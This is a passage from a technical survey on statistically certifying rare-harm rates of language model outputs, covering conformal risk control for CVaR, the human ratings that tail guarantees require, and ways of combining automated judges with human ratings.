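A single calibration prompt with a loss of 1 adds another 80 to the sum, which raises the requirement to 1,599 prompts. Each further such prompt raises it by 800. In a large calibration set, the rule therefore allows about one such prompt in 800. This proportion is right because a population with a loss of 1 on one prompt in 800 and 0.2 on the rest has a CVaR at 0.99 of exactly 0.3.

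In this example, the choice of t affects how many prompts the developer needs and whether any number is enough. If every loss is 0, the developer could have used t = 0 and needed only 333 prompts. If every loss is exactly 0.2, t = 0 gives each prompt a transformed loss of 20, and no number of ratings is enough. Setting t = 0.19 also fails, because the transformed loss is 1.19, while t = 0.25 works but requires 1,499 prompts. Any t above α fails, since the transformed loss is never below t.

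### A target met on average

Because the guarantee is marginal, an individual developer may have a much higher risk. For example, suppose losses are 0 or 1, β = 0.9, α = 0.25, t = 0, and 200 prompts have ratings. The transformed loss is then the original loss divided by 1 − β, so the method reduces to controlling the mean loss with a target of 0.025. If k calibration prompts have a loss of 1, the condition is (10k + 10)/201 ≤ 0.25, so k can be at most 4.

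If the share of harmful prompts rises smoothly with the cut-off, the true CVaR at the chosen cut-off averages 0.249 over all calibration sets, just under the target of 0.25. But it exceeds 0.25 in about 44% of the sets and 0.45 in about 5%.

A developer who wants a high-probability guarantee can apply the rule of Bates and colleagues to the transformed loss, because the risk for a fixed t is again an ordinary average. In the example, the exact binomial bound at 95% confidence accepts a cut-off with at most one harmful calibration prompt, while the marginal rule accepts up to four. The binomial bound is stricter because of the added confidence requirement. Both guarantees hold for 200 prompts and don't rely on asymptotic approximations.

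### A test on battery trading

Yeh and colleagues tested the CVaR rule on electricity trading rather than harm ratings. A neural network forecasts the next day's prices, and a program decides when to charge and discharge a battery. λ scales the size of all trades between 0 and 1, and the loss is the money lost on trades that day. On a day when the trades make a profit, the loss falls as λ rises. The CVaR rule allows this if t is at least the largest possible loss at the strictest setting, and that loss is 0 here. The loss on a profitable day then never exceeds t, so its transformed loss stays at t. The experiments covered targets of 2, 5 and 10 at tail levels of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, using ten networks trained from different random seeds.

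The average realised CVaR was between 65% and 81% of the target, and furthest below it at the 0.99 level. A larger calibration set brought the average closer to the target, with diminishing gains, because the imaginary prompt's share of the average shrinks as the set grows.

At the two lower tail levels, halving t or raising it by half barely changed profit, mostly because the selected t was 0 or close to it. At those levels, the rule did little more than control the average of the positive losses divided by 1 − β. The selected t was well above 0 only at the 0.99 level (4.1 for the target of 10), and halving it reduced the average performance score, which is mainly profit, from 9.0 to 7.7. Larger absolute changes did more damage. At a target of 2 and a tail level of 0.9, raising t from 0 to 2 nearly stopped all trading.

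The proof requires a bound on the largest possible loss. Yeh and colleagues set it at 100λ because no loss in their training and validation data had exceeded that, but a sufficiently unusual day on the electricity market could produce a larger one. The assumption is safer for human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, because they can't exceed 1.

The paper also proposes *conformal risk training*, which accounts for the calibration step while fine-tuning the model. Part of each training batch serves as a small calibration set, and the gradient includes the effect of the model's parameters on λ. In the battery problem, this improved the average performance score by 7% to 23% over calibration alone. On images of the gut, with a target of 1% for the average share of polyp pixels missed, it reduced the share of healthy pixels wrongly marked as polyp from 84% to 47%. The method requires a fresh calibration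 set after training. It also requires access to the model's parameters, so someone who uses a language model through an interface can't apply it.

### Counting the test losses between calibration losses

OQRC applies to n calibration prompts that people have rated and m test prompts that the system will receive later. At a given cut-off, the sorted calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins. The lowest bin lies below the smallest calibration loss, and the highest runs from the largest calibration loss to the maximum possible loss. The method starts from how many of the m test losses fall into each bin.

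Shi and colleagues prove that every possible pattern of counts has the same probability:

$$\mathbb{P}(N_0=x_0,\dots,N_n=x_n)=\frac{n!\,m!}{(n+m)!}.$$

This follows from sorting all n + m losses into one list and noting only which positions hold calibration losses. If the prompts are exchangeable, every choice of n positions is equally likely. Each choice corresponds to exactly one pattern of counts, because the number of test losses between two neighbouring calibration losses is the number of positions between them. Shi and colleagues assume i.i.d. losses, but this step needs only exchangeability and an arbitrary rule for ordering equal losses.

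With two calibration prompts (C) and two test prompts (T), there are six patterns, each with probability 1/6. The last column assumes calibration losses of 0.1 and 0.4 and a maximum loss of 1.

| Order from lowest to highest loss | Test losses in each bin | Largest possible mean test loss |
|---|---|---|
| T T C C | 2, 0, 0 | 0.1 |
| T C T C | 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 |
| C T T C | 0, 2, 0 | 0.4 |
| T C C T | 1, 0, 1 | 0.55 |
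| C T C T | 0, 1, 1 | 0.7 |
| C C T T | 0, 0, 2 | 1 |

Each test loss has a 1/3 chance of exceeding both calibration losses, but the chance that both test losses do so is higher than 1/9 because the two events are not independent. When one test loss exceeds both calibration losses, the calibration losses are probably low, which makes the other test loss more likely to exceed them too.

### From the patterns to a bound

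The bound follows in three steps.

1. For each pattern, raise every test loss to the upper end of its bin, as in the last column of the table. This can only increase the risk.
2. Compute the risk measure (here the mean, but it could be CVaR) for each pattern.
3. Sort the results and take their (1 − δ)-quantile.

In the example, the bound at 50% confidence is the third smallest value, 0.4, and at 80% confidence it is the fifth, 0.7.

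With 200 calibration prompts and 500 test prompts, there are about 10¹⁸⁰ patterns, so Shi and colleagues draw a random sample. To generate each pattern, a program picks 200 different numbers between 1 and 700, and the gaps between them give the counts. By the DKW inequality, 10,000 sampled patterns are enough to estimate the distribution of the results to within 0.014, with 95% probability. If the developer uses the same sampled patterns at every cut-off, the bound never falls as the cut-off rises, whereas the bound with the normal margin can fall.

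The search for the cut-off is the usual one.

A bound on the next 500 prompts is of limited use for a chatbot that answers a million a day. The paper therefore also covers the limit of infinitely many test prompts, where random shares of the population replace the counts. The formula in that appendix mistakenly multiplies each share by the loss at the lower end of its bin, but an upper bound requires the upper end. As printed, the formula gives a bound of 0 whenever all calibration losses are 0, even if people rated only ten prompts. With the upper ends, 200 prompts with a loss of 0 give a 95% confidence bound of 0.149 on CVaR at 0.9. The two-sided DKW band gives 0.96 on the same data.

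If all losses are 0 or 1 and k of the n calibration prompts have a loss of 1, the random share with a loss of 1 has a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. Its (1 − δ)-quantile is exactly the binomial upper bound. OQRC divides that bound by 1 − β and caps the result at 1. With 200 prompts, 95% confidence and a target of 0.25, it would accept at most one harmful calibration prompt, as in the earlier example. OQRC's contribution is therefore for losses that can take values between 0 and 1, where the binomial bound doesn't apply.

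Guaranteeing a confidence level requires more prompts here too. In the example with t = 0.2, β = 0.99 and α = 0.3, if every calibration loss is 0.2, the marginal rule of Yeh and colleagues needs 799 prompts, while the limiting form of OQRC at 95% confidence needs 2,396, about three times as many.

### A gap in the proof

The published proof that this bound is valid has a gap for those intermediate losses. It treats all patterns as equally likely given the developer's calibration set, but they are equally likely only on average over calibration sets. If the calibration losses happen to be low, patterns with many test losses in the highest bin are more likely than the others.

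This matters because the order of the patterns by risk depends on the calibration losses. With calibration losses of 0.1 and 0.4, the pattern (0, 2, 0) gives a lower mean than (1, 0, 1), 0.4 against 0.55. With losses of 0.1 and 0.9, it gives a higher mean, 0.9 against 0.55.

Suppose all losses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the confidence level is 50%. According to the proof, the actual pattern should be among the three lowest-risk patterns of the six at least half the time, but the true probability is 19/48, or 39.6%. The bound still holds here, and the mean of the two test losses is below it with a probability of 62.5%, because raising every loss to the end of its bin makes the bound loose enough. The example therefore refutes a step of the proof but not the theorem. This leaves the finite-sample guarantee unproven for the mean and CVaR of graded losses. The step is sound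 for VaR, which is the loss at a single position in the sorted test losses, so the order of the patterns doesn't depend on the calibration losses.

The choice of cut-off raises a similar difficulty. Shi and colleagues cite the proof by Bates and colleagues, which relies on λ*, the fixed cut-off at which the true risk equals α. That proof applies to the risk in the whole population, provided the bound itself is valid. It doesn't apply unchanged to the risk in a sample of 500 test cases, because the cut-off at which that risk reaches α depends on the cases in the sample.

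### The test with 200 calibration cases

Shi and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks: marking polyps in gut images (798 images), naming the objects in MS-COCO photographs (2,000), and labelling emotions in Reddit comments (5,427). The loss was the share of polyp pixels, objects or emotions that the program missed. They ran 1,000 trials for each task, each with 200 cases for calibration and 500 for testing. The target was 0.4 for CVaR at 0.8, with a confidence level of 0.9. They counted the trials in which the CVaR of the test cases was at most 0.4.

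| Task | L-statistic: trials within target | OQRC: trials within target | Berk–Jones: trials within target | OQRC: average gap to target | Berk–Jones: average gap to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 84.4% | 93.5% | 100% | 0.120 | 0.324 |
| Photographs | 84.1% | 95.9% | 100% | 0.082 | 0.325 |
| Emotions | 84.4% | 92.5% | 100% | 0.139 | 0.336 |

The Berk–Jones bound here is the truncated version. Its gap of 0.325 on the photographs means that the realised CVaR averaged only 0.075 when the user would have accepted 0.4. The program had to list 6.8 objects per photograph to achieve this, compared with 3.3 under OQRC. OQRC reduced the gap by 59% to 75% on the three tasks. The 78.64% in the paper's abstract is for a different measure, the average of the quantiles between 0.85 and 0.95, which is a poor choice for rare harms because it excludes the worst 5% of cases.

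OQRC stayed within the target more often than the required 90%. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the losses, which take only a few values on these tasks. Their theorem on tightness assumes a continuous loss with a density that is nowhere close to 0. In a simulation with such losses, the share of trials within the target approached 90% as the calibration set grew. Human ratings are also discrete, so OQRC will probably also be somewhat conservative when calibrated to them.

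The paper also includes a version without a confidence level, which averages over the patterns instead of taking a quantile. With one test case and the mean as the risk measure, it is identical to conformal risk control. In the experiments, its average CVaR was 0.379 to 0.387 for a target of 0.4, and 0.077 to 0.088 for a target of 0.1. Shi and colleagues write that no earlier method without training could do this for quantile-based risks, and they describe Yeh and colleagues' method as training-based. For CVaR this isn't quite right, because that method's rule with a fixed t works on any finished model, and the training is optional.

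### Why the L-statistic method fell short

The L-statistic method stayed within the target in only 84% of trials instead of the intended 90%. Shi and colleagues conclude that it fails to control the risk validly with small calibration sets, and they omit its gap to the target from their results. Their conclusion is plausible because the normal approximation can be poor with few ratings, but the test was not fair.

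Chen and colleagues' L-statistic method guarantees a bound only on the risk in the population. The test checks whether the risk in a sample of 500 cases is within the target, and a sample's risk is sometimes higher than the population's by chance. Unlike the L-statistic method, OQRC allows for this by taking the size of the test set as an input.

One can work out how a perfectly valid population bound would do in this test. Suppose the normal approximation is exact. The calibration estimate has a standard error of σ/√200, and the risk of the test sample has one of σ/√500. The margin is 1.28 calibration standard errors, but it has to cover the difference between the two samples, whose standard error is larger. The probability that the test risk is within the target is therefore

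$$\Phi\left(1.28\times\sqrt{\frac{500}{200+500}}\right)=\Phi(1.08)\approx 0.86,$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The result is the same when both samples come from a small fixed pool, such as the 798 polyp images.

So the difference in targets explains about four points of the six-point shortfall. By the same calculation, a bound that holds 84% of the time in this test would hold for the population about 88% of the time. The other two points could come from an imperfect normal approximation, but chance also contributes, since a percentage from 1,000 trials has a standard error of about one point. The L-statistic method would need a margin 18% wider to reach 90% in this test.

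Another possible cause is the variance formula. The appendix on the L-statistic method repeats the faulty equation (3) from the 2025 preprint. This equation leaves out the losses, so for CVaR at 0.8 it gives σ ≈ 0.24 whatever the data, and the margin with 200 cases is only 0.022. Shi and colleagues might have used this formula in their program. They promise to release their code but did not do so with the paper, so readers could not check it there.

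A rough check against the reported results suggests that the program probably used a formula that includes the losses, such as the preprint's simpler one for CVaR. Under OQRC, the gap to the target varied across trials with a standard deviation of 0.050 on the photographs, 0.062 on the polyps and 0.074 on the emotions. The realised risk under the L-statistic method probably varied by about as much. If so, a margin of 0.022 would keep the risk within the target in only 61% to 67% of trials. The reported 84% is much higher and close to the 86% expected from a correct margin.

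These results do not show how the methods compare on rare harms. The tasks involved missed pixels and labels, not harm ratings, and at β = 0.8 the tail contained 40 of the 200 calibration cases. A CVaR of 0.4 at that level would allow the program to miss everything in 8% of cases. A developer concerned with one answer in a thousand has far fewer observations in the tail, and the normal margin fails much more badly with so few than it did in these tasks.

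### The tail methods compared

The table covers the methods described so far that choose one cut-off from a fixed calibration set. All except the L-statistic method require a known maximum loss.

| Method | Guarantee | Assumptions about the data | Tightness for CVaR | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the mean, divided by 1 − β | Any sample size; high-probability or marginal, depending on the bound | i.i.d., or exchangeable for the marginal version | Good if few prompts have any loss, poor if mild harm is common | One formula per cut-off |
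| DKW band | Any sample size; high-probability; all distortion risk measures at once | i.i.d. | Very loose: 0.96 at β = 0.9 from 200 prompts with no harm | One formula |
| Berk–Jones | Any sample size; high-probability; all measures at once, or only tail measures if truncated | i.i.d. | Average gap of 0.32 to 0.34 for a target of 0.4 with 200 cases | One critical value for each n and δ |
| L-statistic | High-probability, but only as n grows; one measure chosen beforehand | i.i.d.; continuous losses with positive density | Close to the target with many ratings; too optimistic when harms are rare and ratings few | Sorting and one variance per cut-off |
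| Conformal risk control with fixed t | Any sample size; marginal | Exchangeable; t chosen without the calibration ratings | Realised CVaR 65% to 81% of the target in battery trading; depends on t | One average per cut-off |
| OQRC | Intended to be high-probability at any sample size, for a test set of known size; unproven for CVaR of graded losses | i.i.d. | Average gap of 0.08 to 0.14 for a target of 0.4 with 200 cases | Thousands of simulated patterns, reusable at every cut-off |

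## 2023 to 2026: How many human ratings a tail guarantee needs

All of these guarantees need more ratings as harm becomes rarer. A short calculation gives the minimum number needed for 95% confidence, whichever bound is used.

### Three divided by the number of ratings

Suppose people rate n randomly chosen outputs and find no harm. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

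$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand clean ratings therefore show only that the harm rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean ratings. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version of this interval, which gives a bound of about 3.7/n and raises the requirement from 30,000 ratings to about 37,000.

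More ratings are needed if the sample contains any harmful outputs. One harmful output raises the one-sided bound to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. The system also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, a sample of 30,000 has only a 22% chance of containing no harmful outputs. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, that chance is 74%.

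For losses of 0 or 1, keeping CVaR at level β below α means keeping the harm rate below α(1 − β), which requires about 3/(α(1 − β)) clean prompts. With α = 0.25, that is about 120 prompts at β = 0.9, 1,200 at β = 0.99 and 12,000 at β = 0.999. Each prompt may have dozens of candidate answers to rate, so the 6,000 prompts in the toxicity experiment could have required 192,000 ratings.

With graded losses, the precision of a CVaR estimate depends mainly on the number of prompts in the tail, which is about n(1 − β). The formula for the CVaR of a sample in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) divides the sum of the excess losses by exactly this number. If the losses in the tail exceed VaR by m on average, with standard deviation s, the variance formula for the L-statistic gives a standard error of

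$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2+\beta m^2}{n(1-\beta)}}.$$

With m = 0.3, s = 0.2 and 1,000 rated prompts, the 95% margin is 0.057 at β = 0.9, where the tail holds 100 prompts. At β = 0.99, the tail holds ten prompts and the margin is 0.19. Reducing that margin to 0.057 takes about 10,700 rated prompts.

### Harm the judge missed

Most outputs are harmless, so having people rate only the ones an automated judge flags reduces the number of ratings, but it can't show how many harmful outputs the judge misses. Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs, of which 500 are harmful. The judge flags 1,000 outputs, of which 400 are harmful, and misses the other 100 harmful ones. Rating every flagged output would show that 40% of the flags are correct, but the ratings would be the same whether the 99,000 unflagged outputs included no harmful ones or 10,000.

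If the developer blocks the flagged outputs and assumes the rest are safe, the assumed CVaR is 0 at every level. If each output answers a different prompt, the true CVaR at 0.999 is 1, because the 100 missed outputs make up the entire worst thousandth.

Rating a small random sample of the unflagged outputs doesn't help much. A sample of 500 has a 60% chance of containing no harmful outputs. If it contains none, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.6%, which allows about 590 harmful outputs among the 99,000, more than there were in the original 100,000. With 10,000 ratings, people would typically find ten harmful outputs, and the bound would fall to about 170 harmful outputs.

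*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) studies a general form of this problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. A hospital, for example, may not know what happened to patients who later went elsewhere for care. In one of the paper's examples, 25% of the cases have known labels, half 0 and half 1. One program always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1. If all the hidden labels are 0, the CVaR at level 0.5 is 0.25 for the first program and 1 for the second. If they are all 1, the values are reversed. Collecting more data in the same way can't show which program is safer.

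Mansouri gets usable bounds on CVaR by assuming that the odds of a bad outcome in hidden cases differ from the odds in similar observed cases by at most a factor Γ. For rare harms, this means the hidden rate could be up to about Γ times the observed rate, or 0.3% if the observed rate is 0.1% and Γ = 3. The theory also requires every kind of case to have some chance of being observed, which isn't true when people rate only flagged outputs.

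### Why a good judge doesn't lower the minimum

Even with a good judge, no method can certify a low harm rate with far fewer ratings if its guarantee must hold for any judge. Suppose a method certified a harm rate below α after m clean ratings, with m well below 3/α. Now take a system in which a share α of the outputs is harmful and harm is independent of the judge's scores. However the developer chooses which outputs to rate, each has probability α of being harmful. All m ratings are then clean with probability (1 − α)ᵐ, which is more than 5%. In those cases the developer sees the same data as for a harmless system, so the method wrongly certifies this one more than 5% of the time.

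To use fewer ratings than the minimum, the developer has to assume something about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this with a maximum likelihood method that constrains how bad the judge can be. In the example, if the developer assumes the judge catches between 50% and 90% of all harmful outputs, the 400 it caught imply a total between 444 and 800. This requires no ratings of unflagged outputs, but the range is wrong if the judge's true catch rate falls outside those bounds.

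Without such an assumption, a judge can still reduce the number of human ratings needed, though not below the minimum of 3/α. Most systems produce some harm, and estimating how much usually takes many more ratings than this minimum.

### Correcting the machine scores

*Prediction-powered inference* combines many machine scores with a few human ratings. For N unrated prompts, the developer computes the machine loss L̃(λ), which is the loss if a prediction replaces the human rating. For n rated prompts, the developer also knows the true loss L(λ). The estimated risk is

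$$\hat R_{PP}(\lambda)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde L_j(\lambda)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L_i(\lambda)-\tilde L_i(\lambda)\big].$$

The second term estimates the average error of the machine losses and corrects for it. The machine losses cancel in expectation, so the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is inaccurate. In *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024) build an upper confidence bound from this estimate and choose the cut-off using the rule of Bates and colleagues.

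The rated and unrated prompts must be i.i.d. draws from the same population, and the judge must be fixed in advance. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) points out that the original method assumes an already trained model, so a developer who tunes the judge on human ratings must set aside separate ratings for calibration.

When N is large, the variance of the estimate is close to the variance of L − L̃ divided by n. The method therefore saves ratings only if the judge's errors vary less than the losses, and for rare harms they may not. In the example with 100,000 outputs, the judge makes 600 false alarms and misses 100 harms, so its errors have a variance of 0.0070, compared with 0.0050 for the human ratings. The developer would need 1,400 ratings with the judge to match the precision of 1,000 random ratings without it.

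A later version, PPI++, adjusts the weight given to the predictions, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains. With the best weight for this example, about 0.4, roughly 680 ratings are as good as 1,000. But Einbinder and colleagues keep the weight at 1 for their finite-sample guarantees, because tuning it would require more held-out data.

They propose two finite-sample bounds. The general one pairs each rated prompt with a block of unrated ones, which turns the estimate into an average of n independent numbers between −1 and 2. The other, for losses of 0 or 1, sums two exact binomial bounds, one on the share of outputs the judge flags as harmful and one on the share that are harmful but not flagged. The sum doesn't subtract false alarms, so a judge that flags too much makes the bound loose. In the example, the bound can't fall below 1%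 + 0.1% = 1.1%, more than twice the true rate, however many outputs people rate.

Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on image classification, with a target error of 15% and 90% confidence. With 130 labelled images, a version based on the normal approximation missed the target in 18% of the splits, more than the 10% that 90% confidence allows. The binomial version did best with few labels, and the general version overtook it as the number grew. A method that treated machine labels as human labels failed to control the error. In a second test, a language model read film reviews and stopped once it was confident enough. With 300 labelled reviews, the general version never let the model stop early, but with 4,000 the general version did better than calibration on labelled reviews alone. The paper plots error rates, set sizes and stopping times but doesn't report how many labels the method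 saves.

When a developer uses the method to choose a cut-off λ for harm, every answer that passes has a machine score below λ. If the developer predicts harm only at scores of λ or above, the machine loss is therefore 0 for every prompt, and the estimate is just the average of the human-rated losses. To save ratings, the developer needs a prediction that distinguishes between passing answers, such as a second judge's score or an estimated probability of harm at each score.

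### Choosing which outputs people rate

Another approach is to rate some outputs more often than others and correct for this with weights. In *stratified sampling*, the developer divides the outputs into groups by machine score, has people rate a random sample from each, and computes

$$\hat R=\sum_g w_g\,\bar L_g,$$

where w_g is the group's share of all outputs and L̄_g is the average loss among its rated outputs. The estimate is unbiased as long as the sampling within each group is random and no group goes unrated. Its variance is smallest when the number of ratings in each group is proportional to w_g s_g, where s_g is the standard deviation of the loss in the group. Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*.

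In the example, the flagged outputs have w = 0.01 and s = 0.49, and the unflagged ones have w = 0.99 and s = 0.032. The most efficient design assigns about 13% of the ratings to the flagged outputs and 87% to the unflagged ones, which the judge classified as harmless.

| Method | Ratings needed to match 1,000 random ones |
|---|---|
| Prediction-powered, full weight on the judge | 1,400 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 680 |
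| Stratified, Neyman allocation | 270 |

These figures are for the harm rate among all outputs, and they assume the developer already knows the judge's error rates. Once the system blocks the flagged outputs, only the 100 missed harms matter, so rating flagged outputs no longer helps. The developer can still divide the unflagged outputs by score. Suppose 9,000 have middling scores and contain 80 of the missed harms, and the other 90,000 have low scores and contain 20. Estimating the number of missed harms with a 95% margin of 50 takes about 10,700 ratings with simple random sampling, but only about 5,200 with Neyman allocation.

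The developer has to estimate the standard deviations from early ratings. If the first few hundred ratings of low-scoring outputs are all clean, the estimated standard deviation is 0, and the formula would allocate no more ratings to that group, so some harm could stay undetected permanently. Methods that adjust the sampling as ratings come in therefore give every output a minimum probability of being rated.

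Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, use this approach to choose a cut-off. They mention safety classifiers for language models as one application. Output i goes to a rater with probability qᵢ, which may depend on the output and on all earlier ratings. If Aᵢ is 1 when a person rates it and 0 otherwise, and rᵢ(λ) is a predicted loss, the estimated loss is

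$$\hat L_i(\lambda)=r_i(\lambda)+\frac{A_i}{q_i}\big[L_i(\lambda)-r_i(\lambda)\big].$$

An output with a one-in-ten chance of being rated gets a weight of ten if it is rated, so the estimate is correct on average even if the prediction is poor.

To get a guarantee, Xu and colleagues imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the risk at λ is below α. After n outputs, the gambler has

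$$W_n(\lambda)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1+b_i\big[\alpha-\hat L_i(\lambda)\big]\Big),$$

where the stake bᵢ depends only on earlier data. If the risk is α or higher, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ (Ville's inequality). The developer accepts a cut-off once the wealth has reached 1/δ for it and every stricter one. For δ = 0.05 the wealth has to reach 20. The guarantee is *anytime-valid*, so the developer can check the results after every rating and stop whenever they like. The prompts must still be i.i.d., and the risk must rise with the cut-off.

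The minimum is again about 3/α ratings. If people rate everything and find no harm, the gambler's money reaches 20 after that many ratings at the largest permitted stake. At that stake, however, a single rating with a loss of 1 wipes out the money. Halving the stake doubles the number of clean ratings needed to about 6/α, but a loss of 1 then takes only half the money, which the gambler recovers after another 1.4/α clean ratings.

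Lowering the minimum chance of a rating also shrinks the largest permitted stake, so the procedure needs more outputs. If that chance is 1 in 100 and α is 1 in 10,000, it needs at least three million outputs, or three days of traffic for a chatbot that answers a million prompts a day.

The best policy is again to rate outputs in proportion to the standard deviation of their loss. Xu and colleagues tested such policies on simulated data and image classification, with a target risk of 0.1 and an average of 30% of items labelled. For a given number of labels, the policies got closer to the best safe setting than labelling everything or a random 30% did. Xu and colleagues, too, show the savings only as curves.

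Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combined three language model judges with human ratings to estimate how often people preferred one chatbot's answer to another's. They needed about 870 human labels for a confidence interval of width 0.10, about 21% fewer than the roughly 1,100 needed by the best earlier method. An interval that wide is useful for estimating preferences, but it gives very little information about a harm rate of 1 in 10,000.

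A developer who rates everything but adds new ratings over time can use *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026). It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every cut-off in the sequence has a risk of at most α.

### Extending these methods to the tail

Einbinder, Xu and their colleagues control the mean loss, and Gao and colleagues estimate a mean. *On prediction-powered inference for quantile regression via convolution smoothing* (2026) addresses quantiles with few human labels. It generally gets shorter confidence intervals by using machine predictions, but its theory is asymptotic.

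A developer could extend the mean-based methods to CVaR by using Yeh and colleagues' transformed loss with its threshold fixed in advance. If human ratings lie between 0 and 1, the developer could rescale this loss to the same range and use it with the finite-sample version of either Einbinder's or Xu's method. This would give a high-probability guarantee on CVaR that uses machine scores.

Neither paper tests this, and the savings might be small because dividing by 1 − β magnifies the judge's errors on severe cases along with the losses. The minimum number of ratings also stays the same, so at β = 0.99 and α = 0.25 the developer still needs about 1,200 clean prompts.

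Mansouri gives finite-sample bounds on CVaR when some labels are missing, but his theory covers only binary outcomes. It also requires a value for Γ from outside the data and valid limits on the errors of two fitted models, one for the outcome and one for the chance of observing it.

### Making rare outputs more common

For the rarest harms, the developer may struggle to find any examples to rate. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), reliably estimating the probability of an event that occurs once in 100,000 outputs may take about a million ordinary samples. Searching for prompts that make the model fail is quicker, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that finding a failure does not establish its probability. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats exploration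 and estimation as separate tasks.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much ordinary tests can miss. The researchers gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, an automated judge rated its answers harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

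Their solution is *importance sampling*. They draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers more often, and then weight each answer to correct for this. If p(y) is the probability of answer y under the original model, u(y) is its probability under the unsafe version, and h(y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i)}{u(y_i)}\,h(y_i).$$

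An answer that is 100 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original counts one hundredth as much. The estimate is unbiased if the unsafe version can produce every answer the original can. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimated probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's parameters. Each estimate also applies to only one request, and rewording that request without changing its meaning could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

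This saves model samples, not human ratings, because an automated judge decides whether h(y) is 1 or 0. The result estimates the probability that the judge flags an answer as harmful. If the true probability of harm is 1 in 10,000 but the judge also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, the estimate will be about 11 times the true value. If the judge never flags a certain kind of harm, the estimate will omit it, however many samples the developer draws.

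People could rate the 500 samples instead, which would also reduce the number of human ratings needed. But Nazeri and colleagues point out that this kind of importance sampling gives estimates with no guarantee of accuracy. If the unsafe version rarely produces one kind of harmful answer, the 500 samples may contain none of it, and the estimate will be too low with no sign of a problem.

Nazeri and colleagues compute a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harm for a single prompt. Their program searches for harmful answers and adds up their probabilities under the model, and this sum can't exceed the total probability of harm. A lower bound can prove that a model is too dangerous, but calibration needs an upper bound. The guarantee also depends on the answers' labels, which may come from a classifier or human moderators.

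Other methods estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. A probability of 1 in 10,000 can be written as the product of four conditional probabilities of 1 in 10, each of which is much easier to estimate. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this idea with as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's parameters. They need no judge because they study very long and very repetitive answers, which a program can measure directly. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, so they caution that the probabilities are not estimates of how often these behaviours occur in use.

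### What the ratings cost

Research on these methods usually measures cost by the number of labels, but the price of a label depends on who rates the output, how long each rating takes and how many people rate it. Rating 30,000 outputs at half a minute each takes 250 hours with one rater per output and 750 hours with three.

If the aim is to estimate an average from a fixed number of ratings, and raters' errors cancel out, it is better to rate more outputs once each than fewer outputs several times. Both approaches reduce the noise from rating errors, but rating more outputs also reduces sampling noise.

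When a harm is rare, raters' mistakes can easily outnumber real cases. If a rater wrongly marks one harmless output in 1,000 as harmful, 30,000 ratings will include about 30 false alarms, far too many to certify a harm rate below 1 in 10,000. Having three more people rate each of those 30 outputs adds 90 ratings, compared with 60,000 for having two more people rate every output.

Re-rating only the outputs marked harmful does not catch harm that the first rater missed. If a single rater misses one harmful output in five, the upper bound after n clean ratings is about 3/(0.8n), and the developer needs 37,500 ratings instead of 30,000. Estimating the raters' miss rate requires a separate set of outputs whose harmfulness is already well established.

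Some outputs also cost more to rate than others. An ordinary rater can recognise an insult, but judging whether instructions for a chemical process are dangerous may take an expert. For such cases, Mansouri's method ranks hidden outcomes by how much uncertainty about CVaR each would remove per unit of cost. An expert who costs ten times as much should therefore rate an output only if the rating would remove at least ten times as much uncertainty. In experiments on loan records with known repayments, Mansouri hid some of the outcomes and then used this ranking to choose about 16% of them to reveal. This removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty at a fixed loss threshold, compared with 16% for outcomes chosen at random.

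## 2024 to 2026: Where automated judges depart from people, and when they defer

The number of human ratings a judge saves and the number of answers the system has to refuse both depend on the judge's mistakes. The judge can miss a harm by giving a low score to an answer that people rate as harmful, or raise a false alarm by giving a high score to one they find harmless. A figure such as "90% agreement with people" combines both errors, although they have very different effects on calibration.

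### What each mistake costs

Suppose people rate one answer to each of 1,000 prompts, and give ten answers a 1 for harm and the rest a 0. If the target is a CVaR at 0.99 of at most 0.25, two harmful answers may pass, ignoring the statistical margin. The cut-off is then the third-lowest machine score among the ten harmful answers. If the lowest three scores are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, the cut-off is 0.40, whatever the other seven are.

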